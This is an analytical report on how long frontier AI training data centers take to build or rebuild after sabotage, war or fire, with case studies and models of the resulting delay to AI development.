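Companies rarely announce when the first training run at a new site begins. At Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia (2024), so it was probably under way by the end of August 2024. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a 2026 share prospectus, says that Colossus 2 was training Grok-5. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in October 2025 that Claude was running on chips in the Amazon project that includes New Carlisle, but that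 could mean serving customers rather than training. At the other working sites, training could have begun as soon as the first computers were running.

### What "122 days" covered

Nvidia said that it and xAI (now SpaceXAI) built Colossus in 122 days. Satellite imagery is roughly consistent with that. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work to April 24, 2024, and estimates that 100,000 accelerators were running by September 2, 131 days later.

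But xAI converted a former Electrolux factory, which already had foundations, walls and a roof. Utilities had told xAI that a power connection would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so the company brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it ran turbines before it had formal air permits. The chips must also have been on order before the work began, since new ones take almost eight months to make and install.

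Colossus had 139 megawatts of capacity after those first months, about two-fifths of what it reached in July 2025, 15 months after work began. Grid power came later and in stages. By May 2025, the site was drawing 150 megawatts and had asked for 150 more. Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell by about a fifth for some seven weeks in the fall of 2025, while crews were replacing chillers with cooling towers and finishing another substation.

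xAI used the same approach at Colossus 2. It bought a building of about a million square feet that dated from 2023, and put gas turbines on the site of an old power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the first 110,000 accelerators were running less than eight months after land clearing began. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate of six months for the first 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months at rival sites. SpaceX says it brought the second cluster of 110,000 online in 64 days.

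Building this quickly exposed xAI to legal risk. In mid-2026 Colossus 2 had no utility power and depended on about 59 temporary turbines. Mississippi exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, but environmental and civil rights groups sued, arguing that federal law still requires permits. When one group sought an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

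### Which stage finishes last

The six main stages of construction are land and permits, the building shell, power, cooling, racks, and commissioning. Builders overlap them as much as they can. At New Carlisle, construction went ahead while regulators were still considering the air-quality permit. At Abilene, the developers got their first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying.

Builders at a large site also work on several buildings at once. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that on September 26, 2025, Building 1 was running, crews were still working on Building 2, Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had only just got its roof. The main substation was unfinished, but a smaller one from 2022 could supply the first two buildings. The first building took 16 months from land clearing, and the other seven followed over the next 13 months.

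The table gives examples of how long individual stages take.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional shell | Hyperion, from land clearing to the first finished roofs | Up to 16 months |
| Fabric shell | Prometheus, from land clearing to the first finished roof | 4.5 months |
| Power, cooling and racks | Epoch AI's default, from roof to operation | 5 months |
| Racks alone | Abilene, 50,000 chips in one building | 3 months |
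| New power plant | Hyperion, from land clearing to the first gas plants | 4 years |

Commissioning rarely adds much time at the end, because crews test each system as they finish it. Giga, which builds data centers, starts testing while its crews are still connecting the network. They put an artificial load on the power supply, check that the backup takes over when the grid fails, and test the cooling before the accelerators go in.

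The fabric shells at Prometheus are aluminum-framed tents that Meta calls "rapid deployment structures," according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. Work on one row of six began between April and August 2025, according to city permits cited in Baxtel's *Meta*. By May 2026, the row looked structurally complete, but the gas plant beside it did not. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses infrared drone video from August 31, 2026, to show that four of the six tents and about 69 percent of the plant's turbine capacity were running. Another six tents looked finished by then but may have to wait for a power plant due in 2028.

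Hyperion has the longest wait for power. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* found that three buildings were complete in September 2026 and their cooling was almost finished. The first two gas plants are due at the end of 2028, so the buildings could stand idle for more than two years unless Meta finds temporary power.

At Horinger, by contrast, the delay seems to come after the shell is finished and before the computers are installed. One building was structurally complete, except for some cooling towers, in February 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it didn't start running until May 2026. Buildings there take about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. A similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. If Huawei rebuilt Horinger at its usual pace, construction could take longer than getting new chips.

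### Typical durations and slippage

Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged the time from the start of work to first operation at 20 American sites in Epoch AI's data. Sites that relied mainly on their own power took 13 months, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers suspected that the data overrepresented fast projects and that newer ones would face longer queues for grid connections. They therefore assumed that a typical 100-megawatt project would take 18 months with on-site power and 30 with grid power, plus another 12 months to reach full capacity. Their estimates for other countries, averaged over both kinds of power, range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany.

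These averages exclude planning and land permits before construction, and the choice of starting date can change the result a lot. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) dates construction at New Carlisle from September 2024 and says seven buildings were running seven months later. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts land clearing in February 2024 and says those seven buildings began operating in June 2025, 16 months later. DataCenterNews also describes the campus as fully operational in October 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it had about a fifth of its planned capacity then.

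Even specialists underestimate how long these sites take to build. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when several sites would reach one gigawatt of power, including cooling. The table compares those predictions with Epoch's later records of the sites, using Epoch's usual allowances of 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate | Slip in months |
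|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 | 8 to 14 |

Some of this slippage may come from revised estimates rather than late construction. Epoch AI reports that about one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Plans also grow. Meta announced Hyperion as a $10 billion project in December 2024 (Fortune, 2026), and Epoch AI now expects it to cost about $78 billion, including the chips. Over three weeks in November 2026, Epoch AI raised its projection for the finished site from 1,632 megawatts in 2028 to 2,064 megawatts in 2029.

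### What a rebuilding owner keeps and loses

An owner that rebuilds on the same site already has the land, the drawings and a workforce that knows the design. It probably keeps most of its permits, unless it changes the design or adds turbines. A surviving grid connection may save the most time. New sites that relied on the grid took a year longer than those with their own power, and the owner can avoid much of that wait.

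But crews have to make the site safe and clear the debris before they can build. Insurers may want to inspect the damage first, and many commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so an owner that depends on borrowed money might have to find new financing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the United States and Iran began fighting in 2026, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring a site like Abilene, which cost about $31 billion including its chips, would cost about $1.6 billion, if insurers would cover that much.

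Engineers and electricians are scarce even in peacetime, though an owner could bring them from its other unfinished sites. Some may refuse to work where another attack is likely. The war also disrupted ports in the Emirates that handle building materials. To explore how much this might matter, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed that a short war would delay construction there by six months and a long one by a year. They had little data, so these figures are mostly informed guesses.

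### A fast case and a slow case

Both cases assume a site like Abilene, with eight buildings, 824 megawatts of computing equipment and about 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators. They also assume that the owner can pay for the replacements and receives a fifth of Nvidia's output until it has replaced the lost capacity.

In the fast case, the attack ruins the accelerators and cooling but leaves the walls, roofs and substation intact. The owner gets finished chips from stock and has enough workers to refit all the buildings at once. Clearing up takes one month. Refitting the power and cooling inside the buildings takes two months, which is Epoch AI's figure of five months from roof to operation minus three for racks. Installing the racks then takes about four months at the pace of Colossus 2, which added about 456 megawatts in ten weeks in the spring of 2026.

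In the slow case, the attack destroys everything, including the substation, and the owner has to wait 29 months, the American average, for new transformers. The owner uses no temporary power. Clearing the site takes three months because of the danger and the inspections.

| Task | Fast case (months) | Slow case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Assess damage and clear debris | 1 | 3 |
| Refit surviving buildings | 2 | – |
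| Wait for transformers | – | 29 |
| Install and test the substation | – | 2 |
| Install and test racks | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 38 |

The slow total of 38 months does not add time for constructing the buildings because that happens during the wait for transformers. At Abilene, the whole job took 29 months from land clearing to the last building, including racks. Adding three months for clearing debris and six for wartime interruptions also gives 38 months, so ordering the transformers earlier would not make the project finish sooner. If interruptions lasted a year instead of six months, construction would take longer than the power equipment, raising the total to 44 months.

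The fast case of seven months leaves little room for delay. Replacement chips from stock would all be running after 6.6 months, but newly made ones would take 10.3 months, and the site would not be finished until then. If the work slipped by four months, as Abilene's did, the seven months would become 11 even with chips from stock. Training could resume before the site was complete, perhaps after four months, when the first racks were ready.

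The slow case is close to the 42 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow for a new American site on grid power to reach full capacity, though the site in their example is much smaller. Already having the land and building plans saves little time if the owner has to wait for transformers.

A site that loses its buildings but keeps its power supply falls between these cases. The owner could clear the debris in a month, put up the first tent in another four and a half months, and fit it out in another five. Some computing would return after about ten and a half months, sooner than the 13-month average for new sites with their own power. No tent at Prometheus has been built and put into service that fast, but those tents had to wait for electricity.

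## How long damaged data centers have stayed offline

The rebuilding times of seven and 38 months are estimates, because nobody has wrecked a gigawatt training site. But attacks and accidents have shut down smaller data centers, and their owners have reported how recovery went. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's in Russia in October. Fires closed a South Korean government data center in 2025 and several buildings of the French cloud company OVHcloud in 2021.

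After a data center is damaged, its service, data and building recover at very different speeds. Service is restored when users can work again, on any machines. Data is restored when its owner can read it again, from the damaged machines or a copy. The building is restored when the site is running again. For a training project, the equivalents are resuming the run, recovering a checkpoint and rebuilding the site.

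### Amazon in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are clusters of data centers that are supposed to fail independently, so a customer who uses two zones can stay online if one fails.

In early March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the structures, cut the power, and led to water damage from fire suppression. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, a copy of an early Amazon notice, lists two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates as badly impaired and the third as working normally.

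Companies that rent from Amazon kept dated logs of the outage. *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026), by the monitoring-software company Grafana, records the first errors in the Emirates at 6:43 a.m. UTC on March 2 and a complete outage less than two hours later. That morning, Grafana advised customers to start again with a blank set-up in another region. The outage was still unresolved on May 27, almost three months later.

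As Amazon learned more, it lengthened its recovery forecast from at least a day on March 2 to several months by April 30, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by the database company MongoDB. In September, MongoDB marked the incident as resolved to tidy up its status page, but noted that the outage was continuing.

On March 2 only one zone in Bahrain had a power fault, and MongoDB believed that its customers' databases and backups there still worked. By April 1 those databases had stopped, and customers who had waited for repairs could no longer move them or restore them from backups. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon's Bahrain data centers again in April.

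On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that Amazon also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Amazon was still trying to recover resources in the other two Emirati zones, one of which had worked normally at first.

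Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update "in the coming months," but set no date for reopening. In mid-October the Council on Foreign Relations still described the replacement as something Amazon had committed to do. Iran's security chief warned that week that data centers would be targets if fighting resumed.

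### Yandex in Russia

Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data center at Sasovo on October 8, another at Kaluga on October 9 and a third near Vladimir on October 11. Yandex had six large data centers. The attacks shut down Sasovo and Vladimir entirely and disabled several modules at Kaluga, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

Yandex had prepared to lose one data center by regularly running drills in which it switched one off and moved the work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If its six data centers were equal in size, losing one would increase the load on each of the others by 20 percent. Losing two and part of a third would increase it by between 50 and 100 percent.

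The first strike cut connectivity on Yandex's network to about 70 percent of normal, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex moved work to its other sites but warned that customers might be unable to create new resources. After the third strike, its cloud service went into emergency mode, which an analyst interpreted as a sign that it had no spare capacity left. Yandex advised customers to rent from its competitors.

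The strikes temporarily stopped people across Russia from calling taxis, ordering food, making payments and reading email. They also disrupted banks, retailers and news sites that stored data with Yandex. On October 12, four days after the first strike, Yandex had still not restored all its services.

Yandex restored access to most of the data within about a month. By November 10, it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The other 2.84 percent, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data, and Yandex has since made backups the default.

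The day after the third strike, experts consulted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months, until April 2027. That forecast could be too short, as Amazon's early forecasts were by a wide margin.

The equipment that would be hardest for Russia to replace seems to have survived. Yandex trains its language models on three A100 supercomputers, all of which were at sites that the drones hit, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected their loss to set back Russian AI. Ten days later, Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them and was setting them up elsewhere, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). This is the company's own account, and the headline on *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) still called the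 machines damaged in mid-November.

If Yandex is right, the destroyed equipment was probably mostly ordinary servers, storage and power equipment, though it may have included other accelerators that ran Yandex's services. The supercomputers are a rare example of accelerators being moved after an attack. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) shows that Yandex had removed them from the damaged sites within 18 days of the first strike, but they were not yet back online. The supercomputers were easy to place because each works independently and could go to a different site. Together they had about 3,800 accelerators when Yandex presented them in 2021, roughly a hundredth of the number at Abilene.

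### Two accidental fires

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a data center in Daejeon that ran computers for much of South Korea's government. The fire burned for about 22 hours and destroyed 96 computer systems. The cooling also failed, so the operators shut down the remaining systems before they overheated, which brought the total offline to 709.

Restarting the undamaged systems was slow, partly because many of them relied on storage and network equipment on the burned floor. It took more than three weeks to get half of the 709 systems running again, and the last returned around the end of the year. The government moved some of the destroyed systems to another of its data centers, in Daegu.

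The fire also destroyed a shared drive with 858 terabytes of officials' files. The government had no copy elsewhere because it considered the drive too big to back up. A training project has much less to protect. A full checkpoint of the K2 Team's largest model takes up 7.6 terabytes, so about 110 of them would fit in the same space.

The Strasbourg fire on March 10, 2021, destroyed one of OVHcloud's four data centers there and part of another, and the company had to switch off all four. It restarted the two undamaged ones over the following weeks and gave many other customers replacement servers elsewhere. OVHcloud builds its own servers, so it could raise production without waiting for a supplier. It had planned to reopen the partly burned building but gave up when smoke appeared in a battery room there nine days after the fire.

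The OVHcloud fire destroyed every copy of some customers' data. Some of these customers had paid for backups, but OVHcloud had kept those backups at the same site. The company opened a new data center in Strasbourg about 18 months after the fire.

### Recovery times compared

| Case | Service | Data | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Emirates | Most customers resumed in other regions; local service still impaired after six months | One of three zones lost; recovery unfinished in the other two after six months | No date |
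| Amazon, Bahrain | Most customers resumed in other regions; local service still down after six months | Everything stored only there lost | No date |
| Yandex | Still disrupted four days after the first strike | 97 percent accessible within 33 days; the rest lost | About six months to replace equipment (forecast) |
| Daejeon | Half the systems after more than three weeks, all after about three months | 858-terabyte drive lost | Undamaged rooms in use within weeks |
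| Strasbourg | A few weeks for the undamaged buildings | Lost if the only copy burned | New data center after about 18 months |

Service recovered fastest where operators had working machines elsewhere. Amazon could send customers to regions on other continents, while Yandex had three intact sites that were already full. South Korea had other government data centers, but most of the stopped systems had no duplicate there ready to take over.

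Data recovery depended on whether the owner had made backups before the damage. Yandex customers with backups lost no data, but Amazon decided after more than six months of work that it could not recover some data stored only in Bahrain. That was at least twice the three months that the slow rebuilding case allowed for assessing damage and clearing debris. A developer with a checkpoint in another city could resume training without waiting to find out what was lost.

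Buildings took the longest to replace, and Strasbourg is the only case in which a replacement was completed. Amazon's outages were ongoing when it last reported on them, so those sites will be closed for at least six months. That figure does not show how quickly a determined owner could have repaired them.

### How a training site would differ

Most of Amazon's customers resumed elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that a large training run could do so at full speed. A typical cloud customer needs only a few servers and can rent them almost anywhere, while few sites have the huge linked cluster that a frontier training run needs.

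The physical damage would also differ, because frontier AI data centers are much larger than ordinary ones. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the historical average for a data center at about 100,000 square feet, a tenth of the size of the building that xAI bought for Colossus 2. A drone that closed an ordinary data center might leave most of a campus like Abilene standing. If an attack ruined the whole campus, the owner would have to wait for new chips as well as new buildings.

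The Gulf and Russian sites were also in war zones. Days after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. An owner has little reason to install expensive equipment where another drone may destroy it. Yandex has responded by opening new availability zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The South Korean government and OVHcloud faced no such threat and could begin repairs as soon as their sites were safe.

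Which kind of case is more relevant depends on the saboteur. After a single covert act that looked like an accident, the owner would be in much the same position as OVHcloud. If a rival state had openly struck a site and threatened to do it again, the owner would be in Amazon's position, unsure whether to rebuild there.

Amazon can afford to rebuild. It plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and has announced about $18 billion of data centers in Louisiana this year. But any server it sends to Bahrain is unavailable for a safer site. The Emirates is also reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran has threatened by name. A government racing a rival would have much stronger reasons to rebuild quickly, though it might also choose a different location.

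## From downtime to effective delay

Losing a data center for a year can delay a developer by much less than a year. Suppose an attack destroys a fifth of a developer's computing capacity, about the share at OpenAI's largest site, and rebuilding takes more than a year. If the developer had planned to triple its capacity in the year after the attack, it ends that year with 2.8 times its original capacity instead of 3 times, and reaches 3 times about three weeks late.

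The models a developer can train depend on its effective compute, which is computing capacity multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A developer that doubles its accelerators and halves the computation its methods need has four times the effective compute. Both factors normally keep growing while a damaged site is closed, so the effective delay depends on how fast they grow.

### Growth in computing capacity

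Epoch AI has measured this growth in several ways:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Total capacity of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times |
| Computation used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times |

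Epoch AI's total since 2022 includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. The figure for the largest site is converted from Epoch AI's finding that the record doubles every seven months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in training computation is 4 to 6 times a year.

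A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world total if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their shares. A growth factor of 3 is therefore a reasonable round figure for a leading developer, while 2.5 is closer to the recent pace of chip sales.

### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers need only a third as much training computation to reach the same capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. It also lists an influential 2024 estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 times.

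Other estimates are mostly below 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses families of Meta's models to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. It estimates 5 times a year from one family (95 percent interval 2 to 10) and 4 from another (1 to 10).

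The intervals are wide because developers publish little about their training. A common method is to pick a level of capability and track how the minimum computation needed to reach it falls over time. With only a few models at each level, one pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

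The highest estimates of algorithmic progress describe how quickly developers can match a capability level that someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by weighting the trends at different capability levels, and the median trend in the same data is 16× per year. The examples below use 3× per year, at the cautious end for a developer recovering from an attack.

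### When new deliveries continue

Set a developer's capacity today to 1, and suppose it plans to grow by a factor of *g* a year. It would then have *g*^*x* after *x* years. An attack today destroys a share *f* of its capacity, but new chips keep arriving as planned. After *t* years the developer has *g*^*t* − *f*, and it reaches the level originally due after *x* years when

> *g*^*t* − *f* = *g*^*x*

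Solving for *t* and subtracting *x* gives the delay in years:

> ln(*g*^*x* + *f*)/ln(*g*) − *x*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If capacity triples each year and the attack destroys 90 percent of it, the developer returns to its original level after seven months. It reaches the capacity it had planned for one year after the attack three months late, and the capacity planned for two years after the attack one month late. The delay shrinks because the loss is fixed while planned capacity grows, so 90 percent of today's capacity is only 10 percent of what the developer expects to have in two years.

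Even destroying all existing capacity would delay reaching the level planned for today by only 7.6 months, because planned capacity doubles in that time. If capacity multiplies by 2.5 each year instead of 3, the three delays from a 90 percent loss rise to about eight months, four months and just under two months.

Better algorithms shorten the delay further, because they make up for some of the missing chips. If efficiency also triples each year and the attack does not slow research, effective compute reaches the planned level when

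> 3^*t* × (3^*t* − 0.9) = 9^*x*

The seven-month delay then falls to 4.8 months, and the three-month delay to 1.6.

These formulas count capacity on a given date, but a training run uses capacity over weeks or months. A run under way when the attack came would also lose the time needed to move it. New chips help only if the developer has buildings and power for them, which is a strong assumption after an attack that destroys 90 percent of its capacity.

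### When growth depends on what survives

Losing capacity could also slow later growth. A company that pays for new chips by selling the use of its existing ones would have less money to spend. If capacity grows by a factor of *g* a year from whatever survives, the developer has (1 − *f*) × *g*^*t* after *t* years, and the delay is

> ln(1/(1 − *f*))/ln(*g*)

With the same 90 percent loss and yearly tripling, the delay is about 25 months. The date no longer matters, because the developer stays at a tenth of its planned capacity. The table shows the delay in months for both cases when *g* is 3.

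| Share destroyed | Deliveries continue, level due now | Deliveries continue, level due in 1 year | Deliveries continue, level due in 2 years | Growth depends on surviving capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 25.2 |

Which case is closer to reality depends on who pays for the next chips and whether the attacks continue. AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than sales (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Losing a data center would not damage the factories that make the chips. A government could also direct other companies' computing to the project, since the leading labs use less than half of the world's supply.

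But investors might refuse to pay for more buildings that a rival could destroy. The labs may also take a much larger share of the world's computing within a few years, as Epoch AI expects, which would leave less elsewhere to draw on. And if an attacker kept destroying 90 percent of every new delivery, the developer would stay at a tenth of its planned computing, and the 25-month delay would apply even with unlimited money.

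The two cases can also be combined. Suppose the attack destroys 90 percent of capacity, chips already on order arrive as planned for one year, and growth after that is proportional to the capacity the developer has. At the end of the year, the developer has 2.1 times its original capacity instead of 3 times. From then on it runs ln(3/2.1)/ln(3) years behind, or about four months. If the chips on order covered only six months, it would be about eight months behind.

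The leading American developers have arranged supplies as far ahead as 2028, so a single attack on one of them would probably be closer to the first case. A long campaign, or an attack that frightened away a developer's investors, would be closer to the second.

### How a checkpoint ages

A saved checkpoint loses value while a run is stopped, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Suppose an attack stops a 90-day run halfway. Resuming takes 45 more days of computing, however long the developer waits for suitable machines. If training efficiency triples each year, starting afresh after *t* years takes 90/3^*t* days on the same machines. The two are equal when 3^*t* = 2, at about 7.6 months, and after that starting afresh takes less time than resuming.

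Only the share already completed matters, not the length of the run:

> break-even time in years = ln(1/share of work left)/ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

A run with a fifth of its work left would be worth resuming for almost 18 months after it stopped. A run stopped halfway would be worth resuming for 3.6 months if efficiency grows tenfold a year, and for 11 months if it grows 2.1-fold a year.

The calculation assumes that the new methods require a fresh start. Many do, such as changes to the model's basic design. But a developer can apply better reinforcement learning to an old checkpoint, so the remaining work may also take less compute and the checkpoint may stay useful for longer.

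A developer that moves its run within two weeks should almost always resume from its checkpoint. If it instead waits 38 months for a slow rebuild, it should start over, because with efficiency tripling every year, the whole 90-day run would by then take less than three days on the original number of accelerators. An attacker who also destroyed the checkpoint would therefore add almost nothing to the delay.

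### How much research depends on computing

Algorithms may improve more slowly after an attack, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, spend most of their research and development computing on experiments and other work, as OpenAI does. Final runs took 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. An idea that works in a small model can also fail in a large one, so researchers cannot do all of their testing on small models.

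In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. The elasticity is above 1 if one can readily replace the other, and zero if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

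Two models produced opposite results. In the first, which used the raw amount of research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, so better-chosen experiments could largely replace missing machines. In the second, which used the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers who lost their large experiments could do little to compensate.

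The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a lab divided its computing between research and training, so they assumed the same ratio for every lab and year. A constant ratio would not bias the results, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Other evidence suggests that some improvements help much only when training uses more computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other known innovations added less than another tenfold. Some changes helped more at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an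 older design in one small test and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the computation.

Extrapolating to large models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of its measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) to changes of this kind. It estimates total progress at about 2.1 times a year, much of which may come from growth in computing rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a developer stuck with fewer chips would also lose some of its expected efficiency gains. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation. Better data probably explains more of that improvement.

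AI systems now do some of the research, and they need computing power to run. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. An attack could therefore reduce the research done by AI systems as well as the computing power available for experiments.

The next table shows how much a slowdown in research could affect the delay. It assumes that an attack destroys 90 percent of capacity, that new deliveries continue, and that capacity and efficiency would each have tripled every year. The delay is how much later effective compute reaches the level originally due after one year.

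| Algorithmic progress in the first year | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 |
| Half speed | 4.2 |
| None | 6.9 |

At half speed, efficiency grows by √3, or about 1.7 times, in the first year. This estimate is probably too pessimistic if deliveries continue, since total capacity returns to its original level after seven months. The developer can also protect its research by taking computing from customers, though it would then have less money for new chips if it relied on those sales to buy them.

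The growth rates could change if AI became good enough at research to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has recently made research 9 percent more productive, though that figure is probably rising. Once it reached 15 percent, a project's progress would depend much more on the capabilities it already had, and the fixed yearly factors in these formulas would no longer hold.

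### Absolute and relative delay

The effective delay is an absolute delay because it compares a project only with its own schedule. Relative delay is the change in the gap between that project and its rival. The two delays can differ because an attack on one project may also slow the other.

Developers learn from one another. A follower can train on text written by the leader's model, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that this could cut the computation needed several times over. If sabotage delays the leader's model, the follower has to wait longer for that text. A leader that falls behind can likewise train on text from its rivals' models, provided that they release them. Copying a new method still takes time, since even a developer that learned of it immediately might need three months for a new training run.

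Retaliation can delay the attacker more than the attack delayed its target. Suppose the leader would reach a certain capability in 12 months and the follower in 18. The follower's sabotage delays the leader by seven months, to month 19. The leader retaliates, and the follower loses nine months because it has more trouble replacing its chips, so it finishes in month 27.

The attack delayed the leader by seven months, but the leader's lead grew from six months to eight. The follower's government gained seven months if it wanted more time before anyone reached that capability, but fell two months further behind if it wanted to catch up.

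## What a model of strikes on national computing capacity finds

A developer that loses one site may be able to use computing capacity elsewhere in the country, so a determined attacker might try to destroy capacity nationwide. In 2026 Felix Choussat published a model of how long such attacks would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. He concluded that even extensive attacks would delay a country by roughly one to five years.

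Choussat works at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the MAIM proposal. But he built the model before joining, and Oscar Delaney, a critic of MAIM, mentored him on it. He had studied AI deterrence through attacks on computing during earlier research fellowships, according to AI Frontiers' *Felix Choussat*.

### How the model works

The model starts with the effective compute a developer would need to train an AI at a given capability level. The levels come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include an AI that surpasses human AI researchers and, beyond that, superintelligence.

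Choussat then forecasts how much computing capacity each country will have. He takes worldwide growth from a published forecast and uses Epoch AI's data to divide the total between countries and among their data centers. For software, he uses the AI Futures Project's model, in which more computing capacity speeds up the improvement of algorithms. An attack therefore leaves a country with fewer chips and also slows the improvement of its algorithms.

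Finally, he removes capacity on a chosen date and runs the forecast again. The delay is how much later the country reaches the target than in the forecast without the attack.

He varied the share of national capacity destroyed, whether the attack also hit chip production, whether the attacks continued, and whether the government pooled the surviving capacity in one project. He published the code and an interactive version, and the full method is in the appendix of a longer paper. The model takes the share destroyed as given, so it does not predict whether an attack would succeed or account for how many sites the attacker would have to hit.

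### Data centers or chip factories

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing capacity had very little effect on its progress, because new chips soon replace what the country lost.

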